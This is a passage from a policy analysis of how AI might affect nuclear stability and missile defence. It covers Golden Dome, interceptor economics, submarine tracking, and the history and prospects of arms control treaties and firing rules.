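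*By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of a RAND paper, called AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and said the greater concern was that AI would encourage people to take potentially apocalyptic risks. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as satellites and underwater drones to find the other side's submarines and mobile missiles. Pimpale thinks these projects have always been physically possible but far too expensive.

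The forecast combines several claims, and AI would relax a different limit in each.

| Task | What AI could improve | What would still limit the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling warheads from decoys | Use of faint patterns across many sensors | What the sensors can measure; ignorance of the enemy's decoys |
| Coordinating the layers | Good firing plans almost instantly | Short burn times; how far an interceptor can fly in the time left |
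| Designing interceptors | Engineering work and simulation | Rocket physics; the need for flight tests |
| Producing interceptors | Planning, paperwork and quality control | Factories, materials and launches |
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | Sorting huge amounts of sensor data | How little passes through seawater; the need to find nearly all of them at once |

AI is already very good at some of the work involved. Current systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, explains that this matters for weapons because a laboratory can have AI agents try thousands of solutions to a problem and keep any that work, if the solutions are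 easy to check. Six human experts might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. The paper lists finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that suit this approach.

Missile-defence software is much harder to check than a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify. Nobody can verify before a war that the software will recognise decoys the enemy has kept secret.

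### Two layers that make the same mistake

Even very capable AI would have few of an enemy's real decoys to learn from, and rivals could also mislead it on purpose. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that a country that knows its missile tests are being watched can add details that mislead software trained on the recordings.

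Defence planners usually hope that several imperfect layers will add up to a very good one. Suppose each layer has a leakage of 20 per cent. If the layers' mistakes are independent, two of them let through 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the warheads have a disguise that no layer recognises. Each layer on its own still leaks 20 per cent, so it must be missing one in nine of the remaining warheads. The combined leakage of *n* layers is then:

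0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| One warhead in ten fools every layer | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| All mistakes shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, each of two independent layers would have to stop about 97 per cent of the warheads that reached it. Much better AI might conceivably meet that very high standard. But if one warhead in ten fooled every layer, no number of extra layers would be enough.

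AI could make the layers of a missile defence either more or less likely to share the same mistakes. Golden Dome's command software is meant to give every layer the same picture of an attack. This helps the layers avoid firing at the same target twice, but if a single AI model labels the objects in that picture, its mistakes will spread to every layer. The programme could limit the damage by giving one layer its own sensors and a classifier built by a separate team, though the layers would then coordinate somewhat less well.

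Faster software would help only a little in the boost phase. By the American physicists' timeline, computers take 15 to 20 seconds to calculate a firing solution after a launch is detected. If AI cut that to zero and interceptors left at once, the defence would need about a sixth fewer space-based interceptors against the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and a quarter fewer against the Hwasong-18. That reduction would be useful, but the constellation would still need hundreds or thousands of interceptors, and an attacker could cancel the gain with a missile that burned out slightly sooner.

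### How much cheaper interceptors could get

Pimpale's strongest evidence comes from the budgets of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. Most of that spending is for office work, which AI could take over. The other 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing what they sell, including technicians' wages and materials.

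If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale thinks that many components could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is research and testing, spread over a small number of sales. But a programme that bought thousands of interceptors would spread those costs over more units even without AI.

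The effect of a tenfold cut depends on the type of defence. For land- and sea-based interceptors, estimates of the defender's cost for each dollar the attacker spends ranged from $8 to $70. A tenfold cut would bring this down to between 80 cents and $7, so in the best case the defender could outlast the attacker. For space-based interceptors against ten Hwasong-15s, the cost would fall from $500–$900 to $50–$90, which still heavily favours the attacker. Pimpale's own illustration relies on a larger cut than the one forecast, with the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000.

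These figures also depend on the rival's missiles costing as much as before. If the rival's own AI cut that cost to a third, the defender would have to spend $2.40 for each dollar the attacker spent, rather than 80 cents, and the attacker would again have the advantage.

Physics limits what a better design could achieve. The fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach. Raising an interceptor's speed from 4 to 6 kilometres a second would roughly double the area it could cover against a Hwasong-15, but with ordinary solid fuel it would also at least double the interceptor's weight. The constellation would therefore have half as many satellites but weigh about the same. A lighter kill vehicle would help more, because everything that carries it could shrink too, and AI might well find better materials or electronics that make one possible.

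Simulation could speed up design work. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional methods, and they expect similar gains in simulating other complicated physics. Flight tests are harder to speed up because each needs a target missile, an interceptor and a clear range. Manufacturing also takes time, and the THAAD shortage came from slow production, not a lack of designs. Pimpale says the forecast does not depend on progress in robotics. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI could quickly deliver weapons in the numbers needed for military dominance.

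### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A shield has fewer missiles to intercept if its owner can first destroy most of the rival's arsenal. Pimpale therefore treats search and interception as parts of one project, in which a gain in either makes up for a weakness in the other. This is the most worrying version of the claim because it does not require a perfect shield.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar and most other electromagnetic signals barely penetrate seawater, so navies mainly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Pimpale describes three methods that might work together. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works through cloud and at night, might detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only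 in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would see it only now and then.

AI could help a great deal with the data from such a network, which would be far too much for human analysts. But small drones would still have limited battery power and be unable to send radio messages through water. Horowitz expects these limits to make continuous tracking difficult, and thinks even watching the narrow passages used by British and Chinese submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. A country whose submarines were being tracked could also counter the network cheaply, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

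The search also has to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the searcher has a 95 per cent chance of knowing where each one is. If those chances are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of knowing where all ten are. To be 99 per cent sure of all ten, it would need to be 99.9 per cent sure of each. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine escaped and fired them all, about eight would get through the two independent layers in the earlier example, or 22 if the layers shared a mistake.

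Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. They are large vehicles that mostly keep to roads, and China displays its own in parades, so there are plenty of pictures for training AI to recognise them. AI could then find them in satellite images much faster than people can. But a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Pimpale points out that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. This would reduce the area to about 300 square kilometres, and software using road maps could reduce it further. The owner could respond without advanced AI, by using netting over roads, dummy vehicles or faster trucks.

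Pimpale also suggests that AI could delay retaliation by attacking the computers that carry warnings and orders. This part of the argument is closest to what AI can already do. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which can discover software vulnerabilities. Winter-Levy agrees that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command. But an attacker cannot safely rehearse on the real network, because a detected rehearsal could look like the start of a first strike. Some forces can also retaliate after losing contact with their government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that situation.

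### How big the lead would have to be

Most of these obstacles give the rival time to respond, so much depends on how quickly the leading country moves ahead. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes faster, one side's weapons may be exposed for dangerous periods. The US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than people usually realise, although never well enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect retaliation to remain secure if AI develops gradually, but they are much less sure if it goes from below human ability to far above it within months.

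Generous and colleagues are more pessimistic about adaptation. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late this century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. If AI found a new way to defeat such weapons every year or two, their owners could never catch up by modifying them. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different means of retaliation instead, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, though they acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

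Slow procurement affects the shield as well, because an orbital defence needs years of launches that anyone can watch. A rival would have time to build missiles with shorter burn times or more decoys. It could also use weapons that interceptors cannot reach, such as Russia's nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port. Better analysis of existing intelligence, by contrast, could be nearly invisible. A country might learn to find its rival's launchers by running new software on old satellite pictures. The rival might see only the interceptors going up, perhaps with the plausible explanation that they were meant for North Korean missiles, and would have to guess whether its launchers had already been found.

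A lead in AI may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's to dominate that rival, and that a one-generation lead might achieve little. They also note that AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a determined government from stealing a model. A rival with a stolen or slightly older model could use it to design decoys, make submarines quieter and repair its own networks. Edward Geist of RAND, whom Lalwani cites, argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset gains in surveillance. The side that wants to retaliate also has the easier task, because it only has to leave the attacker unsure whether it has found all its weapons.

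For these reasons, a working shield against Russia or China seems unlikely as long as the rival has comparable AI and several years to respond. These reasons apply less to a smaller nuclear power. North Korea has few missiles, so a tenfold fall in the price of interceptors could greatly help a defence against it, even if AI never made submarines easy to find.

### Acting before the shield exists

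A rival cannot safely wait to find out whether far more capable AI could make a nuclear shield work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists anti-missile systems, "transparent" oceans and the ability to locate every mobile launcher among possible AI-enabled "superweapons". The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that merely trying to build these superweapons could tempt rivals to act before it is too late.

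Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop this into an argument against racing to superintelligence. A country has reason to race only if winning would bring a decisive military advantage. Against a nuclear power, that advantage must include a way to defeat retaliation. The rival therefore has to treat the project as a threat to its survival and attack before the project succeeds, because afterwards it could no longer retaliate. The leader could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide its progress, or if the rivals expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman doubt that either of the first two conditions would hold, and think the third would mean a dangerously close race.

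A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how a shield could affect the other side of the confrontation, the country that owns it. Let π be the chance that a first strike prevents retaliation, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* a fixed cost of acting. The strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds:

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Leaving out the fixed cost, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success makes sense only if the gain from winning is at least as large as the loss from retaliation. At 90 per cent the gain need only be a ninth of the loss, and at 99 per cent about a hundredth. The paper argues that an AI race lacks even this restraint, because the loser would be completely dominated and so gains no safety by waiting. That conclusion depends on total domination, since a loser that kept a few submarines nobody could find would still have a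 good reason to wait.

Sabotage is the obvious alternative to war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses, from spying and secret interference in the training of AI models to open cyberattacks on datacentres and their power plants, and then to bombing, which they consider probably unnecessary. They think the threat of sabotage could deter any country from trying to dominate the others, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They consider burying datacentres a poor protection because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

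Knowing when to act is difficult. Pimpale argues that interference works only early, since later the leading country would already have its powerful models. But the evidence is weakest at that stage. A spy satellite can measure the heat a datacentre gives off, but it cannot show whether the computers inside are running a chatbot, designing an interceptor or searching for submarines. A promise not to develop new ways to defeat nuclear deterrents would also be hard to trust. According to Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of ways to verify how AI chips are used, proving in the long run that a country was keeping such a promise could mean monitoring its entire research system. They add that a country falling behind would do better to use its bargaining power early, before the gap grew.

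Past cases give reason to doubt predictions of preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Winter-Levy suggests that leaders can picture nuclear war clearly but losing an AI race only vaguely, which should make them hesitate to risk war to avoid losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might expect a limited attack on datacentres to stay limited. They cite war games in which countries that fell behind regularly fought the leader, although players in a game risk much less than real governments.

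A rival is more likely to start with measures on its own territory, which it can take without proof of what the other side is doing. It can build more missiles, spread them out and prepare to launch on warning. Winter-Levy warns that such steps may keep retaliation secure but make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and submarines that communicate less are harder to control. A rival could take these risks in response to a shield that turned out not to work.

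The leading country could also misjudge its own technology. Horowitz argues that people tend to overrate a new technology until they learn its limits. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that purported to show, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A cautious president would want to test its output first, but only an actual attack could test it fully.

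## Treaties, design limits and rules that reduce the unwanted effects

A country that cannot tell how well a rival's missile defence will work has reason to prepare for a very effective one. Most measures that governments have tried, or that analysts now propose, reduce this uncertainty by setting limits on something outsiders can see, such as the number or location of a country's interceptors.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | How another country could check |
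|---|---|---|
| Cap on interceptors | Rivals adding warheads to get through | Satellite photographs of silos and radars; interceptors on ships are harder to count |
| Ban on space-based interceptors | Fear of a worldwide shield; weapons in orbit that invite early attack | Tracking of satellites and tests; inspection before launch |
| Interceptors based near North Korea | Chinese and Russian fear for missiles deep inland | Tracking of the ships or drones |
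| Limits on test targets | Regional defences growing into national ones | Radar and satellite tracking of tests |
| Launch notification | False alarms and mistaken interceptions | Comparison of notices with observed launches |
| Sparing warning satellites | Blinding that looks like the start of a first strike | Tracking of nearby satellites; jamming and hacking are harder to trace |
| Firing rules written and rehearsed in advance | Automatic firing at the wrong target | Very little, unless the owner shares test results |
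| Human control of nuclear launches | Nuclear war through a computer's mistake | Very little |

Checking gets harder towards the bottom of the table, because a satellite can photograph a radar but not a program.

### How the 1972 treaty worked

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territory against missiles or provide "a base for such a defense". The treaty rested on the idea that if neither superpower could protect its cities, neither would need extra missiles to be sure of retaliating.

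The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two small areas each, one around the capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. A circle of that size covers about 70,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the continental United States. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The United States kept its defences at the missile field in North Dakota, but shut them down in 1976. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

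The limits on radars mattered as much as the limits on interceptors. A country could build interceptors in a factory and hide them, but the radars that guided them were enormous buildings that took years to construct. A country that wanted a nationwide defence would have had to start with the radars, which would have given its rival years to react. Around its capital, each side could have radars in at most six complexes, each up to 3 kilometres across. At a missile field it could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar deep inland could also guide interceptors over the territory around it.

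The two sides also agreed not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. They could not station interceptors abroad or use launchers that reloaded quickly or fired several interceptors at once.

The United States and the Soviet Union each checked on the other with its own satellites and other sensors. Both promised not to interfere with these sensors or hide things from them, and a joint commission discussed doubtful cases. In 1983 the United States found a large radar under construction near Yeniseysk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border. The Soviet Union had been willing to cheat, but it could not hide something that size. The United States still had to complain for six years before the Soviet Union gave up the radar in 1989, without ever having brought it into service.

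The treaty prevented nationwide defences for 30 years. Its effect on offensive missiles is less clear. The two governments had predicted that the limits would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms", yet the Soviet stockpile grew until the mid-1980s and both sides kept adding MIRVs. They might have built even more if they had faced nationwide defences, but nobody can know how many more.

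### Why the United States left

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. In remarks reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, he said that the treaty hindered the United States in developing ways to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states". A party could withdraw only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. In its diplomatic notes, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states and other groups, some of them prepared to use such weapons against it, and the development of long-range missiles by several states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush (2002), in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, described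 the next task as defence against "limited missile attacks".

Bush was more right about the missile threat from states than from terrorists. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and an ICBM in 2017, while no terrorist group has come close to acquiring a long-range missile. The ABM Treaty was an obstacle to defending against such missiles because it banned defence of the whole country, required the interceptors to be kept in North Dakota or around Washington, and banned testing defences at sea, in the air and in space. Its cap on interceptors was not an obstacle, since it allowed 100 and the United States has 44 today.

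In 2000 the Clinton administration was seeking changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. An amended treaty that allowed a site in Alaska and kept the same cap on interceptors could have permitted much of the ground-based defence the United States later built, and Russia would have known the limits of that defence. President Bush wanted the freedom to try every kind of basing, which Russia was unlikely to grant. He also said that withdrawing from the treaty would not undermine Russian security. President Putin evidently disagreed, and later presented new nuclear weapons as a response to American defences.

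### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did little to limit missile defences, apart from a rule against putting interceptors into launchers built for ICBMs or submarine missiles. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, which ended any prospect of inspections, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

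Putin offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode from that week, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, it expired in August. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

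On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no time frame and announced no limits on weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) considered it a success for China that it had avoided committing to three-way negotiations. In December, the Arms Control Association reported that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

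No treaty now caps the American, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals, and none caps interceptors. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 still bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not Golden Dome's space-based interceptors, which would destroy missiles without a nuclear explosion.

A three-way deal is harder than a two-way one, partly because two countries can agree to have equal numbers of warheads. If each of three countries insists on having as many as the other two combined, only zero satisfies them all. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expresses doubt that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear peers. China has long argued that its arsenal is too small to belong in formal talks.

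The Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to start by freezing the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze on missiles alone would be a poor deal for China if the number of American interceptors kept growing. In May 2025 Russia and China said that Golden Dome created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to arms control, according to Ayala Arboleda and Sooi. Their statement may be partly a bargaining position, but a serious offer to either country would probably have to cover missile defences.

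### Limits on numbers

A country can also limit its own missile defence without a treaty. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi collected the views of experts, who thought that missile defence could be stabilising only within predictable limits and suggested unilateral limits if formal ones could not be agreed.

The rival in the earlier example needs 200 warheads for 100 to arrive, because it expects to lose half of them in a first strike. If every interceptor destroys a warhead, the rival needs 400 warheads when it is sure that the defence will never exceed 100 interceptors, and 2,200 when it fears 1,000. A believable cap of 100 interceptors therefore removes the reason for 1,800 warheads.

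A cap could leave the country exposed if the threat grew. A hundred interceptors would be enough to fire two at each of the 50 ICBMs that North Korea may have by 2035, but only if each missile carried one warhead and no convincing decoys. If each carried three warheads, there would be too few interceptors to fire even one at every warhead. The cap could rise with the threat. In 1995 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a similar principle for regional defences, that their scale should be consistent with the threat. To adjust the cap, governments would have to agree on how many missiles North Korea had, and American and Russian estimates might differ a great deal.

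A unilateral cap is also easy to undo. Congress changed the aim of American missile defence in 2016 just by deleting the word "limited". But ground-based interceptors need silos, which take years to build and are visible from space, so a rival would have time to respond. The rival would have much less warning if the United States loaded more interceptors onto existing ships.

### Defences that cannot reach Russia or China

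Boost-phase interceptors on land, at sea or in the air reach only about 500 kilometres. China's three large silo fields lie roughly 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres west of the Sea of Japan, and Russia's silos are farther away. Interceptors off the North Korean coast could therefore threaten North Korean ICBMs without threatening missiles in those silos.

The American Physical Society panel describes proposals to carry such interceptors on long-endurance drones or other aircraft, "near or even over North Korea, China, or Russia". Flying closer extends the interceptors' reach but brings the drones within range of air defences, and armed drones over China would be unlikely to reassure Beijing. Drones that stayed at a safe distance out at sea would worry China and Russia least, but they are becoming less useful as North Korea moves to solid-fuelled missiles, which burn out before interceptors fired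 from there after a 30-second pause could reach them.

Drones can also move. A drone that patrols off North Korea one month could patrol near a Chinese submarine base the next. Submarines in the Bohai Sea, between North Korea and Beijing, are already much closer to the drones than China's silos are. China could follow the drones on radar, but it would have to trust that they would stay off North Korea. It did not have that kind of trust about the THAAD radar in South Korea, which was also meant to defend against North Korea.

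Orbits that carry space-based interceptors over North Korea also carry them over China's silo fields, because both lie at about 40 degrees north. Most Russian silos lie north of 50 degrees, so a constellation whose orbits went no farther than 45 degrees from the equator would have more trouble reaching missiles launched from them. This limit might reassure Russia a little, but not China. Interceptors in Alaska have a similar problem, because Chinese and North Korean warheads would approach the United States by similar routes.

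### Limits on tests

American and Russian negotiators spent much of the 1990s on another approach, limiting the targets a defence could be tested against. The ABM Treaty did not cover regional defences such as THAAD, but it banned giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, without defining that ability precisely.

Agreements signed in September 1997 allowed regional defences with interceptors that flew at no more than 3 kilometres a second, provided they were not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, which also could not be based in space. The speed limit for targets separated China's CSS-2, a regional missile with a top speed of about 5 kilometres a second, from ICBMs, which reach at least 7.

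Russia had wanted to cap the speed of all interceptors because it feared that an American system might be able to stop Russian missiles even if it had never been tested against them. The United States wanted to judge systems only by the capabilities they had demonstrated. According to the Congressional Research Service, a cap of 3 kilometres a second would have ruled out two Navy designs with speeds of 4 to 4.8 kilometres a second. The American position mostly prevailed, but the agreements never took effect. Russia's concern was reasonable. In November 2020 a US Navy SM-3, designed for regional defence, destroyed a target representing an ICBM.

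Limits on the speed of test targets are still attractive, because other countries can measure a target missile's speed with radar. The limits leave both sides unsure whether regional interceptors could stop an ICBM. A government that had never tested its interceptors against a target that fast would be unwise to rely on them during a first strike, although a nervous rival might still assume that they worked.

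### Notice of launches and tests

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching ICBMs or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, extended launch notification to more than 140 countries and to rockets carrying satellites, but China and North Korea did not join. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi recommend bringing in every country and working with commercial space companies.

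Advance notice of launches could help a good deal. In the earlier example of a warning system with 0.3 false alarms a year, only 3 per cent of alarms were real. If its operators were notified of 90 per cent of harmless launches, and could discount alarms that matched an announced time and place, they would have to take only 0.03 false alarms a year seriously, and 25 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real.

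Launch notices are easy to check because infrared satellites detect the launches anyway. But an attacker could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead. Officers could treat a notice as a reason to wait for another radar reading, but a boost-phase defence has no time to wait, and Washington would trust North Korea's notices least.

Notice of missile-defence tests is meant to show rivals how much a system can do. The 1997 package included advance notice of tests against ballistic targets, visits to test ranges and yearly exchanges of information about plans. The United States could offer something similar for Golden Dome. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi also want the United States to explain the programme's specific objectives, but the programme's managers have so far kept the design secret.

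The Pentagon could publish the number and speed of its interceptors while keeping secret how the defence tells warheads from decoys. A rival needs to know the number and speed to judge whether its retaliation would get through, but knowing how the defence identifies warheads would help it design better decoys. Openness reassures a rival only if the defence is limited and the rival is willing to listen, and China was not willing to in the case of THAAD.

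### Leaving warning satellites alone

The ABM Treaty and New START both banned interference with the satellites and other sensors that each side used to check compliance, but those bans ended with the treaties. A 1971 agreement with no end date requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their warning systems that could lead to nuclear war, but it does not ban the interference itself.

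Russia is helping China to develop early-warning systems. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi report a suggestion that once China relies on its own warning satellites, China, Russia and the United States may all see a reason not to interfere with one another's.

A promise not to attack American warning satellites is difficult to agree on, mainly because those satellites also help missile defences find their targets. The promise would protect some of Golden Dome's sensors, so Russia and China would be giving up one of their better ways of countering American missile defence. The United States could make the deal fairer by covering only the high-orbit satellites that first detect a launch, and leaving out the low-orbit ones that track missiles for its interceptors.

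A minimum distance between satellites would be the easiest rule to check, because telescopes on the ground can measure it. It would be much harder to prove who had dazzled a sensor with a laser or broken into its control software.

### Rules for the software

Whatever its rivals do, a country has good reason to adopt firing rules for automated defences, because the rules protect it from its own mistakes. Under the kind of rule that Gopalaswamy and Dant want for Golden Dome, a space-based interceptor might fire only if the missile was launched from inside North Korea, two kinds of sensor confirmed the launch and no launch notice matched it. The rule could also name the officer who may waive each condition. Officials could argue about the rule in peacetime instead of during the 120 seconds available against a Hwasong-18.

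Engineers can test such rules on recordings of real launches. At 200 satellite launches a year, ten years of recordings would cover 2,000 harmless rockets. If the rules never triggered an interceptor against any of them, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of mistaken firings was below about 0.15 per cent per launch. That still allows for one mistaken firing about every three years. These tests can therefore expose a bad rule but cannot prove that a rule is safe, and they do not cover wartime conditions, which are absent from the recordings.

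Engineers also need to test machine-learning software on types of object that were not in its training data. They can remove every example of one type of decoy, train the software on the rest and then test it on the missing type. The software should flag the object as unfamiliar. If it classifies the decoy as a warhead with 98 per cent confidence, it has failed, however well it performs on familiar objects. Engineers can repeat this for each type they know about, but independent teams still need to invent new ones. Engineers also have to decide what the defence does with an unfamiliar object when there is no time to ask an officer.

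A rival could verify very little of this. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare software with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can similarly measure what a neural network will do, and methods for examining a network's internal workings are not yet conclusive. Even if they were, the owner could install a different program after the inspectors left.

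Fujimoto and Benz also point out that AI changes quickly while negotiations are slow. Perry World House replies that people often overstate this problem, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. It adds that because private companies developed much of AI, some standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement could refer to them. Governments could start with confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. For missile defence, they could publish their testing methods and tell one another about near misses.

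### Promises that people will decide

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording does not cover interceptors or the warning systems that would inform the decision. Biden's 2022 promise also covered actions critical to informing the president, so it might extend to sensors used for both nuclear warning and missile defence, but not to the decision to fire an interceptor. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

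The newest understanding may be broader. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

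The difference between Bessent's two descriptions matters for missile defence. If the agreement covers any military decision, it appears to rule out the fully automatic setting that General Guetlein has described for Golden Dome, at least where AI chooses the target. If it covers only major operations, firing at a single missile may be exempt. Patriot and Aegis can fire automatically using written rules, so an agreement about AI might not apply to them under either description. It is also unclear what a person would have to do to count as involved. Switching Golden Dome to fully automatic an hour before the attack might be enough.
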